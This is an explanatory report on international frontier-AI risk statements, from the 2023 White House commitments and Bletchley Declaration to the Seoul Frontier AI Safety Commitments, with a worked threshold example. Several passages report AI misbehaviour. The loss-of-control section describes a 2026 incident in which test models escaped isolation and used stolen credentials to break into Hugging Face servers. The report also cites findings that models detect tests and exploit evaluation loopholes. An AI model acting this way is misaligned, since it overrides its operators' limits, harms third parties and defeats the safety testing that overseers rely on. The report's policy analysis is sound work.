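# International statements on frontier AI risk, from the Bletchley Declaration to the US–China talks

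## What these statements are, and what came before Bletchley

International statements on frontier AI risk are public texts in which governments, companies or scientists acknowledge that the most capable AI systems could do severe harm. Most also contain promises to manage that harm. The best known is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which governments including those of the United States and China endorsed at a summit at Bletchley Park, the former codebreaking centre in England. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced their own texts, and governments were still issuing new ones in late 2026. None of these texts creates a legal duty. Over the same years, the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have also held government-to-government talks on AI risk.

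### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines them as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. The set changes as new models are released. In October 2023 it consisted mainly of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Officials focused on frontier models because nobody, including the developers, could reliably predict what a new one would be able to do. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, reports that users often found abilities that tests before release had missed.

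The summit's planners focused on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national governments.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. By the autumn of 2023, people on underground hacking forums were claiming that tools like ChatGPT helped them recreate malicious software quickly in many programming languages. The more serious worry was that AI could give similar help with biological or chemical weapons. The UK government was cautious about judging this risk because studies had not yet compared what a model adds with what a person could find through a web search.

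Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The British discussion paper describes two ways this could happen. People may hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or better than human staff, until taking control back becomes impractical. Or a system may act to increase its own influence. It would need both a disposition to do this, which could come from a malicious instruction or from goals its developers never intended, and the ability to overcome countermeasures. In 2023, many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and some argued that the subject distracted from harms AI was already causing. Ministers and researchers who discussed it at Bletchley started from the view that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable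 chairs' summaries* (2023).

A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Some safeguards were switched off, and OpenAI believed the test environment was "highly isolated". The models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to obtain information they needed for the test. Associated Press reporters described the incident and the doubts about it in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), published by ABC News. Some observers were not surprised, since humans had turned safeguards off, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted that talk of dangerous models suits a company that needs to raise money. The episode fits the first half of the definition better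 than the second, because the models went beyond what OpenAI had set them to do, but OpenAI was able to investigate and report on it afterwards.

### Treaties, declarations, voluntary commitments and readouts

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a state that ignores one breaks that law. The other parties can demand that it comply or repair the damage, and some treaties let them take the dispute to a court.

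In this report, a declaration is a text that states agree to in public and that creates no legal duty. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a set of guidelines for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, classes such texts as political commitments, whose force is exclusively political or moral. International lawyers generally agree, according to *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, that an agreement is binding only if the parties intend it to be. A document's title is weak evidence of that intention. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that the United States has signed some "memoranda of understanding" that it regards as fully binding. If a government does nothing to carry out a declaration, nobody can sue it, but other governments, journalists and voters can criticize it for that. The consequences depend on how much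 they care.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and no court enforces. A company that does nothing to keep its promise risks its reputation and may give lawmakers a reason to replace the promise with a statute.

A readout, which is one government's own published account of a meeting with another, is weaker still. Hollis defines an agreement as requiring mutual consent to a commitment about future behaviour, which a text by a single author cannot show. If a government does nothing after a meeting, outsiders can say it broke a promise only if both sides' readouts record that promise. This limitation matters for the US–China talks because much of their public record consists of readouts.

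### Six questions to put to any such text

- Who signed it, and who stayed out?
- Which risks do the signatories name?
- How strong are the verbs?
- Is there a threshold, meaning a level of risk, set in advance, at which a signatory must act or stop?
- Is there a deadline?
- Who checks?

In these statements, to "recognise" a risk is to accept a description of it, to "resolve" to do something is to announce an intention, and to "commit" is to promise an act. Hollis lists "shall", "must", "agree" and "undertake" as signs of a treaty, and "should", "seek", "intend" and "expect" as signs of a political commitment. The US State Department advises negotiators to keep "shall", "agree" and "undertake" out of any text that they do not want to be binding, and is wary even of "will". In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments accordingly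 "recognise", "affirm" and "resolve", and they "encourage" companies to be open about their plans. Even a firm verb can be weakened by the one after it, since a promise to "work toward" something is hard to break.

American AI companies made several promises at the White House in July 2023, including one on public reporting. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states, "They commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope."

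"They" refers to the companies, of which there were seven at first, all American. No Chinese developer was among them then or joined later. Risk comes up only in the next sentence, under which the reports "should" cover effects on fairness and bias, as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, though each company decides how much about those tests it can responsibly disclose.

"Commit to publish" is as strong as a voluntary text allows, because it promises a definite act and anyone can see whether a report exists. But the commitment sets no risk threshold. "Within scope" limits it to generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. This limit determines when a company must publish a report, not what it must do about the findings. A developer could publish alarming test results and release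 the model the same day without breaking the commitment. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023, which would cover nearly every flagship model since, or the day of release, which would exclude a model that only equals a rival's.

The commitments also set no deadline for a report, although as a whole they took effect immediately and were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Associated Press reporters wrote in Fortune (2023) that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The public can do part of that work for published reports, but not for the companies' promise to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it).

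### From May to October 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation explained on the statement's page that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show experts how many of their colleagues took those risks seriously.

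The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists and both Turing Award winners, signed, as did the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so scientists from the United States and China had signed a shared warning before their governments did. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader of Meta had signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the time before the atomic bomb and called for as much effort as countries had put into avoiding nuclear war.

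However, the signatories promised nothing. A few politicians signed as individuals, but no government did. Governments had yet to say whether they agreed, what they would count as mitigation, and who would carry it out.

The White House commitments came seven weeks later and were far more practical. On 21 July President Joe Biden convened the seven companies named in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises. The first was to "red-team" new models, which means having testers inside and outside the company try to make them do harm. The testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, control physical equipment, or copy itself. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information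 on dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Users were to get public reports, and watermarks or similar means of recognising AI-generated sound and images. The remaining two promises, to give priority to research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, are so broad that a company could hardly fail to keep them.

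Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The companies have kept their promises unevenly.

The Biden administration presented the commitments as a stopgap, calling them a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, similarly says that binding rules would take time and that the commitments provided some accountability in the meantime. The administration had consulted twenty foreign governments, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Brazil, but not China. Unlike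 an arrangement between one government and companies on its own territory, a summit could bring in other states and settle whether anyone besides the developers and the experts they chose would test the models.

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, took up the first of these tasks. Under Japan's presidency, its members had set up the Hiroshima Process, a series of negotiations on advanced AI, and on 30 October 2023 their leaders endorsed a code of conduct for developers. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions and shares whole phrases with the White House text. Inflection, one of the first seven companies, welcomed the code for that reason, and its statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as a way to make the July commitments operate globally.

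The G7 governments listed more risks than the White House had. Both lists included biological, chemical and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves, and societal harms. The G7 added nuclear weapons, models that train other models, and two more societal harms, disinformation and threats to democratic values. It also asked developers to manage risks throughout a system's life, testing it at several points before release and monitoring it afterward.

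The code is softer on the other questions. It mostly uses "should", and in several places developers "are encouraged" to act. Its closest equivalent to a threshold is a provision against developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 did not define "substantial". On monitoring, the governments committed only to developing proposals for tools. The code also came with no list of companies that had committed to it. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers to do so and looked forward to the British summit two days later. Work on the wider package continued after that summit. Ministers endorsed it on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

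China was not part of the G7 talks and had by then put forward its own plan. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for the countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The initiative was a proposal to the rest of the world and had no signatories besides China.

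Beijing's view of the risks was closer to Washington's and London's than their rivalry might suggest. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for a testing system based on risk levels, for joint work against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, and for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It did not define the risk levels, set any dates or name an inspector.

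The dispute was over who should make the rules. China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It also objected to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, very likely a reference to US limits on sales of advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022. It wanted all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, a larger voice for developing countries, and discussions at the United Nations about a new international institution. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) devotes more space to these political demands than to the control of AI systems, which probably reflects Beijing's priorities that month.

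By the end of October, American companies, the G7 and China had each stated in writing that developers should test advanced AI for serious risks, but the American and Chinese governments had not yet accepted the same text. The UK government planned a meeting of only about 100 participants, which left it open to the complaint Beijing had just made about exclusive groups. The first of the meeting's five objectives was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need to act on them.

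## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

About 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, the first text about frontier AI risk that both the American and the Chinese governments had accepted. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, joined several AI companies in a statement on testing new models before release.

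### What the governments agreed

The declaration first mentions frontier AI in the fourth of its ten paragraphs. In the first, the governments affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The second is about the good AI could do in areas such as health, education and clean energy. In the third, the governments affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing" problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. Britain had meant to leave bias and misinformation to other bodies, so their place near the top of the text was probably a concession to governments that cared more about them than about future models.

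The fourth paragraph of the UK government's official text defines frontier AI, closely following the definition that the summit's planners had used. It also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, which might include a system that only designs proteins. The definition has no numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so it stays current as models improve, but two governments could easily disagree about whether a particular model falls under it.

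According to the same paragraph, the risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a system does what the people responsible for it want. The governments were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI making disinformation worse. In its strongest sentence, the declaration states that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' "most significant capabilities". The governments did not estimate how likely such harm is or define "catastrophic". They also did not mention extinction, although the *Statement on AI Risk* had done so in May and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had raised it in a speech the week before.

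Bloomberg reporters saw an earlier, blunter draft, dated 16 October, that Britain had sent to the countries attending. It attributed the harm to the models' "most dangerous capabilities", as The Japan Times (2023) reported, and warned that AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control", according to The National (2023). The final declaration contains neither the phrase about capabilities nor the warning. Not every edit softened the text, since "significant, even catastrophic" harm became "serious, even catastrophic". But the final declaration does not explain how people might lose control of an AI system, and it is unclear which governments wanted that explanation left out.

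In the fifth paragraph the governments "resolve" to cooperate but allow for national differences. The declaration says countries should consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase repeated later in the agenda. The governments will work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The sixth paragraph is mostly about including more countries and helping developing ones build AI capacity.

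The declaration's seventh paragraph says that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the systems' safety, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring, monitoring and reducing harmful capabilities, but do not promise to require this by law.

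Under the agenda for cooperation, the governments will identify the risks that worry all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks as models improve. Each country will also write its own "risk-based policies" and collaborate with the others "as appropriate". The policies are to include more openness from developers, ways of measuring what models can do, tools for testing them, and more expertise inside government. In the last two paragraphs, the governments resolve to support an international research network and to keep talking, and they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

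That meeting is the only future date in the declaration, so companies have no deadlines. The governments accept that harm could be catastrophic, but they name no test result or level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model or a state must step in. They also created no inspectorate to check compliance, asked for no progress reports and did not arrange to review one another's policies. A country could meet nearly all of the declaration's commitments by attending the next summit and paying for some research.

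The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several ideas stronger than those in the declaration, which participants raised and put off to later summits. One was that governments might presume a model to be dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, perhaps only above a certain level of capability, creating "gates" that the model had to pass before release. Governments might also test models during training, or limit how often a system may fail. Multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. These ideas probably came too late to affect the declaration, because officials had aimed to settle its wording by 25 October.

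### The invitation to China

The Financial Times reported that the British government at first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". In September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that the government had invited China. In remarks published by HuffPost UK, he argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the technology.

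Several members of Sunak's Conservative Party objected to his inviting China. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". On 26 October, less than a week before the summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported her view that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit.

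Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Even some Conservatives who wanted a tougher policy on China agreed. The MP Bob Seely thought that Beijing might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before talks began. City AM's *UK minister* quotes a narrower defence from the minister for AI, Jonathan Berry, who said the talks would be about safety, not about innovations that Britain would share only with allies.

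Truss's prediction is hard to test because the declaration imposes no duties on anyone. That also weakens her objection, since Britain would lose little if China ignored it. Her supporters could answer that Britain also gained little from China's agreement.

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) explains why the government took the political risk of inviting China. The invitation fitted awkwardly with British policy, which treated China as an "epoch-defining" challenge and had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of the country's 5G network. But Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI governance, and because several G7 leaders were staying away, the summit would matter more if China came.

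Beijing also had reasons to hesitate. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative. Chatham House thought China was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. Chinese officials had also learned from the British press that Sunak might exclude them from half the summit. In the state-run newspaper Global Times, Qin An of the China Society of Police Law called this an example of the West's tendency to provoke confrontation.

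China attended, and the declaration's wording made it easy for both China and the United States to sign, since neither had to give up anything it cared about. The governments defer twice to national circumstances and legal frameworks, so neither country had to change a law. The passages on developing countries and on including more of the world resemble demands in Xi's initiative, which the British chair's summary mentions by name. The text does not mention chip controls, the two countries' main quarrel over AI. The passage on developers was milder than the promises the White House had obtained from companies in July. None of this proves why either government signed.

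On 1 November the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke on the same stage. Raimondo said that despite competition between nations "we can and must search for global solutions to global problems", according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), published by the University of Southampton. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported Wu as saying that Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework". Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi discussed AI when they met in California.

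The other countries on the list include India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so the group was much wider than the G7. Russia is not on the list. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

### The second day and the testing statement

Wu did not appear in the official photograph or at any public event on 2 November. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions for like-minded countries. But a day later, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the summit's second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) adds that the ministry referred questions about the arrangements to Britain, where a government spokesperson declined to comment.

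It is unclear which meeting Wu attended. Sunak led a closed session with Vice President Kamala Harris, the European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the heads of AI companies, while other British ministers chaired separate roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes the roundtable discussions but does not list the participants. As a vice minister, Wu seems more likely to have attended one of the roundtables.

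China's more important exclusion was from the day's main agreement, on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the European Union as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, none of them Chinese. Eighteen countries that had accepted the declaration the day before did not take part, including China, India, Brazil and the Netherlands.

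Even people at the summit confused the two texts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attended the closing session. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he wrote that 28 governments, including China's, had jointly committed to testing before release. The official list of participants contradicts that claim.

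The testing statement is more definite than the declaration. Its participants accept that someone other than the developer should evaluate frontier models before and after release, and that governments have an "increasing role" in ensuring this. The tests should cover capabilities that threaten national security or public safety or could significantly harm society. Governments will plan to share the results, when it is safe, with other countries where the model will be available. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models.

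Under the White House commitments, companies had promised to arrange outside testing themselves. Sunak wanted governments to do some of it. *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* quotes him as saying of the developers, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". The UK government presented the testing agreement as a move away from leaving responsibility for judging safety "solely with the companies".

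The statement therefore names a possible checker, which the declaration does not, but gives it no power. Governments "plan" to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and the participants did not say how early a company must provide access or what happens if a model does badly. Von der Leyen said that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers must also act quickly when problems appear after release.

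The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the statement, and it is unclear whether Britain had asked China to. Agreement would have been difficult either way, because the tests would look for capabilities that matter to national security and the statement refers to cooperation with governments that have "aligned interests". It would be much easier for the United States and China to agree that AI might help someone build a weapon than to show each other which models would do so.

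### Institutes, a scientific report and more summits

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to carry out research and this kind of testing. The institute's first task was to prepare an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, some of which companies planned to release in 2024. The British government welcomed companies' promises to let the institute test their models before release, but the institute's access depended on the companies' goodwill.

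Harris had announced an American institute on 1 November, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The companies promised to cooperate with that institute too. Other governments soon followed, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the British institute as the blueprint for a growing network in other countries. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

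The countries at Bletchley, including China, also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the May statement on extinction, to chair it. Academics would write the report, and participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. The model was the UN's climate panel, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) by Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. Ninety-six experts worked on it, with nominations from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

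The International AI Safety Report summarizes existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second and latest edition in February 2026. They narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid repeating the work of a new UN scientific panel. They found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so the planned testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

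In 2025 the report added two shorter updates between its full editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could no longer capture the pace of change. The second edition reported in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and newer models already far exceed that figure.

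The report has also lost American support. China and other countries nominated members to the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Bengio said that the American government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. It has not explained whether it disliked the contents or was withdrawing from international projects in general. The scientists can still work without its support, and several of the writers are at American universities. But the governments at Bletchley wanted a description of the risks that they would all accept, and the country with most of the leading developers no longer endorses the report they commissioned.

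South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year later, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Seoul summit took place in May 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025.

### Criticisms and replies

Many commentators found the declaration vague. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023) still considered it a solid start. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was harsher. It welcomed Raimondo and Wu's joint appearance but argued that this was not the breakthrough it seemed, because governments had already agreed on a recommendation about AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in November 2021. That comparison is only partly fair, since the UNESCO text came a year before ChatGPT and dealt with the ethics of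 AI in general.

Defenders of the summit mostly pointed to what came with the declaration. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, contrasted the text's "warm words" with concrete announcements such as the agreement on testing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and accepted that both agreements were thin on detail. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that the word "summit" had raised false hopes of a binding treaty, when Bletchley was closer to a conference and the alternative was no meeting at all. He also thought a series of such meetings would help because officials and companies work to deadlines. This is a good defence of holding the summit, though the declaration is still vague.

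Critics also complained that large companies had too much influence. Executives sat with heads of government in the closed session, and Sunak ended the summit by publicly interviewing Elon Musk, the owner of xAI. Musk had told other participants that governments should not rush to legislate. Some critics had the opposite worry, that the biggest companies wanted regulation because smaller rivals would find it expensive to comply. Martin took this seriously but saw no way to make progress without the companies that were investing billions in the technology. The complaint applies more to the testing statement, to which the companies were parties, than to the declaration, which only governments adopted. The testing statement also made the companies' own tests less decisive, at least on paper.

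The longest argument was about whether the summit gave too much attention to distant dangers. Cuéllar reported that some delegates wanted more on bias, disinformation and lost jobs. The British replied in the chair's summary that governments could deal with frontier risks and present harms at the same time. Martin objected that time and money were limited. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while ordinary software flaws allowed data theft on an industrial scale. He thought fear of human extinction could distract governments in the same way.

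His analogy fits extinction better than it fits the dangers the governments named. At Bletchley, they said they were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states now use AI in real cyberattacks, and that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

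## The Seoul summit and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to set levels of risk at which they would hold back a model. Governments had set no such level at Bletchley six months earlier. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the summit. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second.

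The Seoul summit was smaller than Bletchley. Fewer countries took part and OpenAI did not send its chief executive, according to Yang (2024) in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, written for the state-run China Daily. The hosts had added innovation and "inclusivity" to the agenda. CSIS, in *The AI Seoul Summit*, saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted the focus on safety.

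Companies joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments issued three texts of their own: the Seoul Declaration, a statement of intent on a network of AI safety institutes, and a ministerial statement. China's government signed none of the three, but one Chinese company joined the commitments.

### What the companies promised

The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, according to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Hollis lists "undertake" among the verbs that signal a treaty, but companies cannot make treaties, and the sentence containing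 the word also calls the commitments voluntary.

The opening part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments repeats the White House commitments of July 2023 almost point for point, including red-teaming, protecting unreleased model weights, and working on the world's greatest challenges. The document then adds eight numbered commitments, grouped under three outcomes.

Commitments I to V fall under the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Under commitment I, a company must assess a frontier model's risks throughout the model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.

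Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitors whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and take advice from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, the government of the country where it has its headquarters. A company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

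Under commitment III, the company explains how it will choose and apply measures that keep risks within its thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights. Under commitment IV, the company sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing can keep the risk below that level. The White House commitments had no such promise, and the G7 code had only a softer provision against "substantial" risks. Under commitment V, the companies keep investing in their ability to do all this, including better ways of measuring risk.

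The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment, VI, in which companies agree to adhere to the first five and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for doing so. Someone at the company must therefore be responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and must have enough staff to find out. But the commitment does not require that person to be independent of the managers who want to release the model.

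The third outcome is transparency to outsiders. Under commitment VII, companies tell the public how they are carrying out the other commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and they weigh that benefit themselves. They should still share more detail privately with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under commitment VIII, they explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess a model's risks, the quality of the framework and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" allow a company to meet this commitment by announcing that it involves no outsiders.

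Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, including by loosening or tightening a threshold, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed frontier safety policies before signing the commitments, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation, describes those policies as an inspiration for the commitments. In effect, the British and South Korean governments persuaded other developers to promise what these three had already begun to do.

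### A worked example

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such arrangements "if-then commitments", in which the developer takes a step it chose beforehand if a model reaches a certain capability. The following example uses an imaginary company and invented numbers to show how the eight commitments should work together.

The company worries that its next model could help untrained people make a biological weapon. It defines the risk as intolerable if such people are at least twice as likely to write a workable plan with the model as with an ordinary web search. It publishes this threshold in its safety framework, along with its reasons for choosing it and a description of the kind of help it covers (commitment II).

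Before release, the company runs a trial with two groups of 100 volunteers, one using web search and the other using the model (commitment I). Experts judge that 10 people in the web-search group and 18 in the model group produced a workable plan. The ratio is 1.8, just under the threshold of 2.

The model has not reached the company's threshold, so the company does not have to stop, but it must keep track of how close the model is, which in practice means testing again as training continues. It should also have safeguards ready, since it has already explained which ones it would use (commitment III). It might train the model to refuse dangerous questions, add a filter that blocks suspicious conversations, and tighten security around the weights.

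After more training, 25 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model, so the ratio is now 2.5. The company follows the procedure it set out in advance (commitment IV) and repeats the trial with the safeguards switched on. If only 12 people succeed, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the company may judge the remaining risk low enough to release the model. If the volunteers quickly find a way round the filter and 24 succeed, the company must hold the model back and stop developing it until it finds safeguards that work, or abandon the model if it finds none.

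The other commitments apply throughout. The company names an official to decide whether the model may go ahead and provides enough staff to run the trials (VI). It publishes the results but shares details that would help an attacker only with its government (VII). It also states whether any outside biologists checked its work (VIII).

Commitment V matters because the first trial was too small. With 10 successes in one group and 18 in the other, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.7. The model might have given no help, or it might already have been far above the threshold. A careful company would run a larger trial before relying on the result, but the commitments do not specify how certain the company must be.

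The example is also easier for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. If anyone can download the weights, users can remove many of the safeguards, so a trial with the safeguards on would reveal little about the risk. This was a practical problem for several signatories, including Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. Both promoted their open-source models in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK Government's press release announcing the commitments.

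### What each company decides for itself

The company makes almost every judgement in the example. It chose a ratio of 2 instead of 1.5 or 5, designed the trial, treated an uncertain result as a pass and decided which safeguards were good enough. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), describes the thresholds as the points at which the company itself would consider a risk intolerable. A company could set these thresholds so high that no model is likely to reach them and still claim to have kept its promise.

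The companies had promised only to publish their own risk thresholds by the summit in France, which some press coverage missed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* has a heading stating that the thresholds would "be decided in France", which suggests that the companies would agree on a common set there.

Even a threshold chosen in good faith may measure the wrong thing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published the month after the summit, points out that companies increasingly defined thresholds by what models can do, and that it was unclear whether such thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level. In the example, a ratio of 2 describes how much the model helps one person. The danger to the public also depends on how many people would try and how many of those with a workable plan could carry it out.

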